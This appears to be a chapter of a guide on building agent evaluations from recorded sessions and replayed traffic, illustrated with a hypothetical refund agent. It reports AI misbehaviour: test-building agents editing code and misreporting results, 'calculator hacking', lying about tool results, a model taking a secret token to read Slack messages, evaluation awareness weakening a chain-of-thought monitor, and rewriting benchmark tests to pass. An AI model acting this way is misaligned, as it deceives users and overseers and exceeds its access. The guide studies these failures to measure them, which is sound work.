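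Sometimes a team can't restore the code and tools as they were when a session was recorded. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "time travel" problem. At Meta, code search covers mainly the current code, and old tools expire after 30 to 365 days. *REAP* therefore starts from the current code and removes the change that the programmer accepted in the recorded session. This fails once later changes conflict with the removal, so the task set has to be rebuilt regularly. One version had 132 tasks, and the five models tested each solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them.

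The shop could restore a backup from before the session, or take today's records and undo everything that has happened since. The second method can miss a later change that gives away the answer, such as a colleague's note in the customer's file that says "refund failed, called customer." For a similar reason, Jha and colleagues removed requests that gave the number of the accepted change, which an agent could have looked up. The shop also needs a simulated payment service that rejects every refund to the closed card.

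A rebuilt task should reproduce the original failure. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to software bugs. Each test must fail on the version that introduced the bug and pass on the one that fixed it, and a program repeats both runs in fresh environments. Only 172 of 522 candidates qualified. The most common problem was that the test did not fail on the faulty version, which happened in 141 cases. In another 64, the agents preparing the tests broke the rules, for example by editing the program under test or misreporting results. A team that lets agents build its tests should therefore check their work.

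An agent fails less consistently than ordinary software with a bug. If the old refund agent makes the false promise in 30% of trials, there is about a 6% chance ($0.7^8$) that eight trials will contain no false promise. If the failure doesn't appear at first, the team should run more trials and look for differences between the rebuilt session and the original before discarding the case.

### Removing personal data without removing the difficulty

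The team replaces the customer's name, email address, postcode and card number with invented ones. The new values have to be the same in her messages and the shop's records, or the identity check will fail for a reason that wasn't in the session. If the team changes the dates, it should shift them all by the same number of days so that the headphones are still 15 days old.

Careless editing can make the task easier. A program that removes financial details might delete the customer's remark about changing banks, which was an early hint that the refund could fail. If another customer typed the letter O instead of a zero in her postcode, replacing it with a correctly formatted postcode would remove the problem the agent had to solve. *AI Evals* recommends checking that the redaction tool hasn't missed any personal details and that the edited trace preserves the behaviour under test. If the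 team has permission to use the original, it can run the old agent several times on both versions. If the agent makes a false promise in six of eight trials with the original but in only one of eight with the edited copy, that would suggest the editing changed the task.

### A goal revealed gradually

The customer didn't ask for a refund until she knew that she could return the headphones. If the new agent offers one immediately, her recorded second message no longer fits. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, therefore have a model work out what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. For the headphones, the result might look like this:

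| What the customer wants | When she raises it | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether she can return the headphones | In her first message | The agent gives the correct answer |
| Her money back | Once she knows she can return them, or when the agent offers | A refund or a handover to a colleague |
| To mention her change of bank | When she asks for or accepts the refund | Nothing further |

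Wu and colleagues' simulated user stays closer to the recording. It decides when to send each message but keeps the original content and order. To compare the approaches, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 coding sessions with two agents. They instructed one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user is faithful, the second agent should do better. It won 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulated user and 55.6% with SWE-Together's, where chance would give 50%. Only the SWE-WhatIf result was statistically significant.

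SWE-Together's simulated user often had no message that fitted the new situation. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf's simulated user. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested their simulated users, four annotators couldn't reliably tell them from real ones, so a simulated user can seem realistic and still fail to object when it should. In 52% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user had a different fault, asking for work that the real user had never requested.

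When the user's goal is simple, a fixed program can play the user instead of a language model. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns logs from building sensors, which contain no agent sessions, into 532 multi-turn tasks. In some, the user asks for a reading without giving the time, and the program supplies the time only when the agent asks. The logs never change and the process uses no randomness, so rebuilding the tasks from the same inputs produces identical files.

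### Writing the checker

The recorded session ended badly, so it can't serve as the reference solution. The team has to write one based on the shop's policy: verify the customer, open the order, attempt the refund, escalate when it fails, and explain that a colleague will arrange the payment. The agent passes if it issues no refund, escalates exactly once and doesn't claim that the money has been sent. Code can check the first two conditions in the database, but a model judge or a person has to check the third.

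The customer's reaction doesn't reliably show whether the agent succeeded. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted any result they did not object to, and acknowledge that this misses silent dissatisfaction. Here the customer even thanked the agent, because she didn't know the refund had failed.

Wu and colleagues finalize each task's rubric before any agent attempts the task. The rubric may draw on the original solution, but it describes what the software should do without prescribing particular code. When they graded the original solutions against these rubrics, only 73 of 93 (78%) passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned things that finished code can't show, such as explaining a change to the user. Some solutions were also incomplete or wrong. The shop should remove requirements that only reflect how the recorded conversation happened to go.

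The steps before the final answer are also worth checking. In 123 of the 216 failed runs that Kim and Lee analysed, the final answer passed its check. Final-answer checks caught everything that had gone wrong in only 14 runs. The other checks caught mistakes such as using the wrong sensor or skipping a required step. But two reviewers accepted the answers in 30 of the 31 failed runs they read, so some of those mistakes may not have mattered much to a user.

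### TraceDance: from a query to a set of continuations

For a decision-point continuation, the team doesn't have to rebuild anything, because the model's tool calls are never carried out. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, automated the construction of such tests. They used 252,557 sessions from two agent harnesses, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tasks, run mostly with ByteDance's Doubao models. The system works in five steps:

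1. Describe the behaviour. A developer writes a query in plain language, such as "the agent says it has refunded the customer although the payment failed". The system looks for a match in a catalogue of behaviours that people have reviewed. If there is none, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a new specification and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews it.
2. Scan the traces with code. A small program called an anchor looks for visible signs of the behaviour. For the refund agent, it could look for a failed issue_refund call followed by a message containing "refunded". Scanning requires no language model, so the program can search every session.
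3. Confirm the candidates. A cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checks whether the behaviour really occurred and whether the session contained enough information to make a better decision.
4. Cut the session. The test keeps the instructions, messages, tool definitions and tool results up to the decision. It leaves out the original model's private reasoning, which could mislead the model under test.
5. Grade the next turn. The model under test writes a message, calls tools, or does both. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) score this turn from 0 to 5 using a rubric for that behaviour. An average of at least 4 is a pass.

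Where the session ends depends on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Where the session ends | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to take | Before the bad action | Before it issues a refund without checking identity |
| How to respond to a failure | After the failure, before the response | After the payment error, before it repeats the same call |
| What to claim | After the work, before the claim | After the payment error, before it reports a refund |

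In the headphones session, the last two cuts fall in the same place, so their tests would differ only in the rubric. If the agent had retried the payment twice before claiming success, the cut for the claim would come after the last retry.

The anchor's conditions determine which failures end up in the test. One query was for agents that started using a new software package without adding it to the project's dependency list. The first anchor required the agent to edit the list later, so it excluded agents that never did. Fixing this raised the number of matching sessions from 3 to 32. In another check, the cheap model read sessions directly and confirmed 67 cases of false reassurance, but the anchor had found only 42 of them. That anchor looked for recent tool errors, so it missed some problems that only the user had mentioned. The shop's anchor would likewise miss an agent that promised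 a refund without ever calling issue_refund.

Still, scanning first saves a lot of reading. Across three test queries, anchors led to an average of 57 confirmed sessions for 10 million tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 17 when the cheap model read sessions directly. Building a set of about 40 tests took an average of 25 million tokens, or roughly 0.6 million per test. Shi and colleagues used about 4.6 million tokens, costing $1.01, for each software task they kept. The two projects used different models and materials, so the comparison is rough.

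TraceDance produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. People checked 100 of these, and both annotators confirmed the behaviour in 84.

Nine leading models of mid-2026 passed 26.7% of the time on average, ranging from 22.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. They did best on tests that required a well-formed tool call (67.9%) and worst on tests that required checking something before going on (8.1%). They averaged 11.9% on the tests closest to the headphones case, where the model had to report that part of a task had failed.

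### What the scores mean

These pass rates don't mean that the models mishandle nearly three-quarters of ordinary requests. Every test case comes from a session in which an earlier model failed, which makes the set harder than ordinary traffic. Suppose that several situations are equally common, and the old agent fails with probability $p_i$ in situation $i$. If the team collects the failures and runs the same agent on those situations again, the expected failure rate is

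$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This is at least as high as the average of the $p_i$. For example, if the agent misreports 18% of one half of failed payments and 2% of the other half, its overall failure rate is 10%, but its rate on the cases collected from its failures would be 16.4%. Other models may fail more often in different situations. Min and colleagues found no sign that the cases were especially difficult for the newer Doubao model, even though most of the cases came from its predecessors.

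A failed test also doesn't always mean that the model repeated the bad behaviour. Of the failed responses, 38.1% repeated it, 57.0% avoided it but didn't meet the full rubric, and the rest were unclear. Overall, roughly 28% of responses showed the bad behaviour, about the same share as passed. The pass rate for checking first depends heavily on the pass mark, rising from 8.1% to 26.8% when the mark is lowered from 4 to 3. It is the lowest of the four groups of behaviours at either mark, so the weakness is real.

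Some responses may fail because the test ends too soon. In one recorded session, an agent had to install software for a script, but the installation failed. The error message listed several fixes, such as creating a separate Python environment. Kimi-K3 created the environment and passed with an average score of 4.33. Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the software was already installed, and all three judges gave it 2, though it might have fixed the problem on its next turn. Similarly, responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same situations. Of the 457 to-do list responses, 416 called no other tool, so the judges couldn't see whether the model would carry out its plan.

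The judges add more uncertainty. They agreed with people on 81.0% of pass or fail decisions, but people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed slightly more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.40 between judges and people and 0.31 between people. The low agreement between people suggests the rubrics were hard to apply consistently. The annotators complained most often about unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores.

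Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves. When Min and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first 99.9% of the time, although several models below it were too close to rank. A model that ranks high overall can still do badly on one behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 27.8% of the tests in which an error message stated the correction, while Kimi-K3 passed 57.8%. The shop should therefore compare two versions of its agent on the behaviour it wants to fix.

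TraceDance gives every model the instructions from the original session. To test new instructions, the shop would have to insert them into the recording, where the old agent's earlier turns might violate them. A full task avoids this problem because the new agent handles the conversation from the beginning.

A pass rate on these tests, like a score on a synthetic suite, doesn't measure how often the tested situations arise. To estimate that, the team needs a representative sample of traffic, which the next section covers.

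### Consent, retention and traces that nobody may read

Min and colleagues collected their sessions under the products' terms of service, removed identifying details before using the sessions for research, and did not release the traces. Kim and colleagues took more precautions in a study with 16 users of coding agents. Participants gave informed consent and knew that model providers would receive their sessions. The researchers replaced passwords and identifying details on the participants' own computers, uploaded only the parts they needed, and deleted the sessions and simulated users after generating the replays. These precautions give users more control, but people who volunteer their sessions may not resemble the rest of a shop's customers.

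Continuations spread personal data especially widely, because every model under test and every judge receives the recorded conversation. TraceDance's evaluation involved ten models. Full tasks can replace the customer's messages with new ones, but the simulated user may still copy her writing style. Kim and colleagues warn that others could use such simulations to imitate real people without their consent. The shop can leave the style out without losing much. In their comparison of agents that repeated or avoided known mistakes, leaving it out lowered the win rate only from 66.3% to 62.9%.

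The shop also has to decide how long to keep each test. If it deletes customer conversations after 90 days, the same rule should apply to any continuation that contains one, unless the team has removed everything that could identify the customer. Each test should also record which session it came from, so the team can find it if the customer asks the shop to delete her data. A full task with an invented customer and rewritten messages is easier to keep, since it needs only the facts that made the request difficult.

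If the developers are not allowed to read traces, *AI Evals* recommends first looking for exceptions, such as real sessions from test users or from customers who agree to share them. The next option is to work with experts who already have access. The shop's support staff, for example, could mark false promises while handling escalated conversations. The third option is to use redacted traces, and the last resort is synthetic data.

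Kim and Lee's program can build tests on an organisation's own computers without sending out the raw data. A similar program at the shop could extract order ages, amounts, error codes and the sequence of tool calls, then invent customers with the same problems. The test would include the closed card but not the customer's remark about changing banks, because that remark appeared only in her message.

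## Replaying production traffic to predict failure rates

Before the shop releases a new version of its refund agent, it may want to know how often that version will promise customers refunds that never arrive. To estimate this rate, the shop needs a random sample of its traffic rather than a collection of past failures.

Tests on hard prompts and tests on typical traffic can give very different failure rates. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy on 17.8% of a set of hard prompts taken from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. On conversations typical of ordinary traffic, the estimate was 0.056% of replies, about 300 times lower. The hard prompts produce many failures to study, but only the second figure estimates how often users will encounter such failures.

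OpenAI calls the method behind the second figure Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what happened after release. It builds on work that Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published in December 2025, and refines the categories of misbehaviour used there.

### The five steps

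For the refund agent, the method would work like this:

1. Sample. A program picks customer messages at random from recent sessions. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which gives a prefix, and deletes everything after it.
2. Regenerate. The new version of the agent writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the live one as possible.
3. Audit. A model searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
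4. Freeze and forecast. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. Check. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic. It looks for behaviours missing from the list, and compares each forecast with the real rate.

Like TraceDance, the method grades only the next turn, but it samples prefixes at random and lets the agent use tools before answering. This gives a failure rate per reply. If 0.05% of replies contain a false promise and sessions average four replies, up to 0.2% of sessions contain one.

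In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Their main data came from ChatGPT, though, and the result may not hold for agents. For example, a refund agent that now asks an extra question may make its mistake only after the customer answers, so a one-turn simulation would miss it.

### How good the forecasts were

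The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool call. The sample excluded business accounts, outside developers' applications and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

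Most forecasts were close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table compares the simulation with two forecasting methods that need fewer resources. One uses OpenAI's hard prompts, which cover only disallowed content, and the other assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The first two rows cover three releases, and the last two cover only GPT-5.4.

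| | Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted the right direction | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard prompts predicted the right direction | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |
| Simulation came closer than hard prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation came closer than the previous rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Simulation did better only where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Its lead of 12 to 7 also depends partly on one behaviour, extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model had failed any extremism prompt, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10. The three misses are still a fair criticism of the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect an increase, and GPT-5.4's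 real rate of extremist content was more than five times its predecessor's.

Assuming the previous rate turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result. If a behaviour occurred in $K$ of $N$ real replies, the loss was

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest when $p = K/N$. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test for an advantage gave $p = 0.66$, so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain over the previous rate.

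That average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The simulation forecast 127 replies with fabricated facts per 100,000, when the real rate was 322 and the previous rate was 268. If this behaviour were excluded, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than the previous rates. Excluding lying about tools would have made the simulation compare even worse, because it forecast 198 for that behaviour when the real rate was 207 and the previous rate was only 65. A single release with 20 behaviours isn't enough to determine which method is better on average.

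Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the competing methods. With these corrections, the advantage over hard prompts had a p-value of 0.047, but they don't treat it as a confirmed finding because they had already seen the results.

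The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had performed a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since in 200,000 replies these rates amount to 3 or 4 cases and 70 cases.

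Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release. But they already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common. It was also the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic, so nobody knows how often the audit would miss one.

### Why the environment caused the largest errors

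A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 also replay its own traffic after release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

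The first factor on the right isolates the error from the conversations, and the second isolates the error from the environment. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the rate and the other halves it. For the behaviours with the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

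This makes sense if people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2 a few months earlier. But a flaw in the environment can prevent a behaviour from occurring at all. For example, the replay for the customer with the headphones and the closed bank card starts from her request for the money, and the new agent then calls issue_refund. If the test version of that tool always reports success, the agent never faces a failed payment, and the team predicts that it will make no false promises.

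Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that the cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's. They have since fixed this mismatch, but they expect tools that depend on outside data to remain a harder problem.

Before trusting a forecast, the shop can test its environment by having the current version of the agent replay a sample of that version's recent traffic. If 0.4% of live replies contain a false promise but only 0.1% of replayed ones do, the environment misses some failures, and a forecast for the new version would probably be too low as well.

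Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic because, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next. They also warn against relying on the method when a product gains major new abilities. If the refund agent learns to create return labels, customers will start asking for things that hardly appear in the old sessions.

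### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a reply. It can't make them on live systems, since it might cause the very damage the team is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the tool results, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex. The second model had four aids:

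- the original session, so that a repeated call could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

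The test may make the simulation look better than it is. The judge, GPT-5.4, also produced the tool results, and a different judge might notice things it missed. The sample also contained only sessions whose code the researchers could fully restore. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were similar to those in real use, though OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the error bars.

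OpenAI has since used the method to compare models for internal use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the same 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

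The difference is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. The simulation was also less convincing this time. The judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one in 42.6% of pairs.

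The refund agent has far fewer tools, and the shop can replace most of the guesswork with a working copy of its database. The shop still needs the original session to know which payments failed and why. A model could simulate services the shop doesn't control, such as a courier's tracking system.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each respond to about 100,000 prefixes of these conversations, then compared the resulting failure rates with real rates from ChatGPT.

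Forecasts for the misalignment categories, which are mostly kinds of deception, were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. The average error rose to a factor of 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually can't see either. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, although none of the original conversations came from that model.

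The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those for the other behaviours. These six are most of the eight misalignment categories, so the 37 and the 3.6 can't be the same kind of average, and a few very large errors probably explain the 37. WildChat also represents agent traffic poorly. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

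Public data may be better for comparing models than for predicting rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists largely of everyday chat. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well under pressure. Another possibility, suggested by Sheahan and Carroll, is that common faults such as making things up may drive Petri's overall scores too. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which alone would produce much of the agreement. The researchers had to infer some model names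 in the Petri results from release dates. For individual behaviours, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat results identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Replayed traffic should arouse less suspicion because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

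| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the session as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

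The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that it considered the question while working. Much of the difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations classified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Here GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is probably the easiest case. The Codex results were less reassuring for Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect how Astra reasons in general. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious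 flags than Sol, though this would miss any suspicions the models didn't write down.

This problem is worse in constructed tests. According to the news site Transformer, the research organisation Apollo, which also tested Astra, said that given so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The customer in the shop's kettle case writes from an address at example.com, a domain reserved for examples, which a model could easily recognise. Replayed sessions can contain the same clue if the shop's redaction program replaces every real address with one at example.com.

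### How many replies to replay

Replaying traffic can reveal only behaviours that occur in the sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a share $q$ of replies, the team needs enough random replies $n$ to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, about 300 replays are needed if it occurs in 1% of replies, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. The 100,000 conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed were enough for a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would have about a 10% chance of appearing among a million.

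By the same rule, if the shop replays 2,000 replies and finds no false promise, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. An agent that writes 10,000 replies a month could still make as many as 15 false promises.

An audit can easily overlook one bad reply among 100,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They then calculated how common new behaviours had to be for the audit to have a 95% chance of catching all of them, allowing for up to ten. For roughly 700,000 real conversations, the threshold was about 0.003%, a rate at which each behaviour would be expected to occur about 20 times.

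Estimating a rate takes more data than finding a single case. With $k$ cases, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, which is 32% for 10 cases and 10% for 100. Grader errors also matter more when a behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, it will flag about 100 in every 100,000 replies even if the behaviour never occurs.

A shop with less traffic can sample some kinds of session more heavily and correct for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. Suppose that 1% of the refund agent's replies involve a failed payment, and the new version makes a false promise in 5% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 0.05%, so the shop would need to replay about 6,000 random replies to expect to see one. If it replays only sessions with failed payments, about 60 are enough. To get the overall rate, it weights each group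 by its share of traffic:

$$r = 0.01 \times r_{\text{failed payment}} + 0.99 \times r_{\text{other}}.$$

The shop still has to replay some ordinary sessions to estimate the second term, because the agent might also promise a refund without trying to issue one. The other replies make up 99% of traffic, so if even 0.1% of them contained such a promise, the total would triple.

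## Checking that the tests are sound

Every pass rate depends on verdicts about single runs, and those verdicts can be wrong. A test case can fail an agent that did the work properly, which sends developers looking for a fault the agent doesn't have. It can also pass an agent that didn't do the work properly, which lets a real fault reach customers.

### Good work that fails

In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after what Anthropic describes as repairs to the tests and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's researchers, reports that the new harness raised the score from 42% to 78% and the repairs raised it to 95%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the harness.

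The researchers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range predicted by those runs. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was that single number, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The researchers changed eight verdicts from fail to pass and removed one task, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. These faults had been hard to spot when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to encounter them.

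A grader can also conflict with the task's instructions. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had several tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score but whose graders required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored them did better.

The τ²-bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by using a loophole needs a different fix. Someone has to decide whether the airline wants agents to use the loophole, and then correct either the policy or the test.

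Unfair failures can also make one model look better than another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on data analysis tasks, and the newer one led by nine points. He found in the transcripts that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned by adding a LIMIT clause. This happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the lead disappeared.

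### Bad work that passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, had a worse flaw, because agents could overwrite its password-protected test archive without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100%.

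One suite can contain both kinds of error. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 45 hardest CORE-Bench tasks using traces from the strongest agents. They found 15 errors in the tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from saved results without running the code. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. The top five agents still scored between 97% and 100%, so shortcuts don't explain their high scores.

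### How common faulty tests are

Zhu and colleagues used such cases to develop the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers how benchmarks report their results and limitations.

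Other researchers have since counted faults on a larger scale or in more detail. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine over 34,000 tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

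| Audit | Material | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 agent benchmarks | Task validity in 7, outcome validity in 7, reporting in all 10 |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | Major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of agent tasks |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 45 CORE-Bench tasks | 15 errors, and 20 tasks with shortcuts |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues | 150 recorded failures from 5 benchmarks | 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts |
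| Buchanan and colleagues | 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | 28 tasks in need of repair |

These figures measure different things. The 25.7% comes from a model that read the tasks without running them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared a similar audit with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had proposed independently. The audit had found 14 of 21 faults, and 58% of its findings clearly matched one of the repairs. Its true precision is probably higher, since the maintainers' list was incomplete. The 15.3% is better supported, because people reviewed 104 of the 150 runs, including every run on which two model judges disagreed. But it covers only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how often these benchmarks pass bad work. About two-thirds of the wrong verdicts came from graders that rejected valid results, and the rest came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery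 percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired tasks. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. A faulty suite can therefore understate an agent's improvement, and the error grows as the agent gets better.

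### Five checks for each test case

The first check is whether two people who know the work independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic adds that they should be able to do the task themselves. Suppose a customer returns two 60-dollar lamps from one order. One colleague would let the agent refund both because each costs less than the shop's 100-dollar limit, while another would want it to escalate because the total is 120 dollars. Nobody can grade this case until the shop decides whether its limit applies to each item or to the total.

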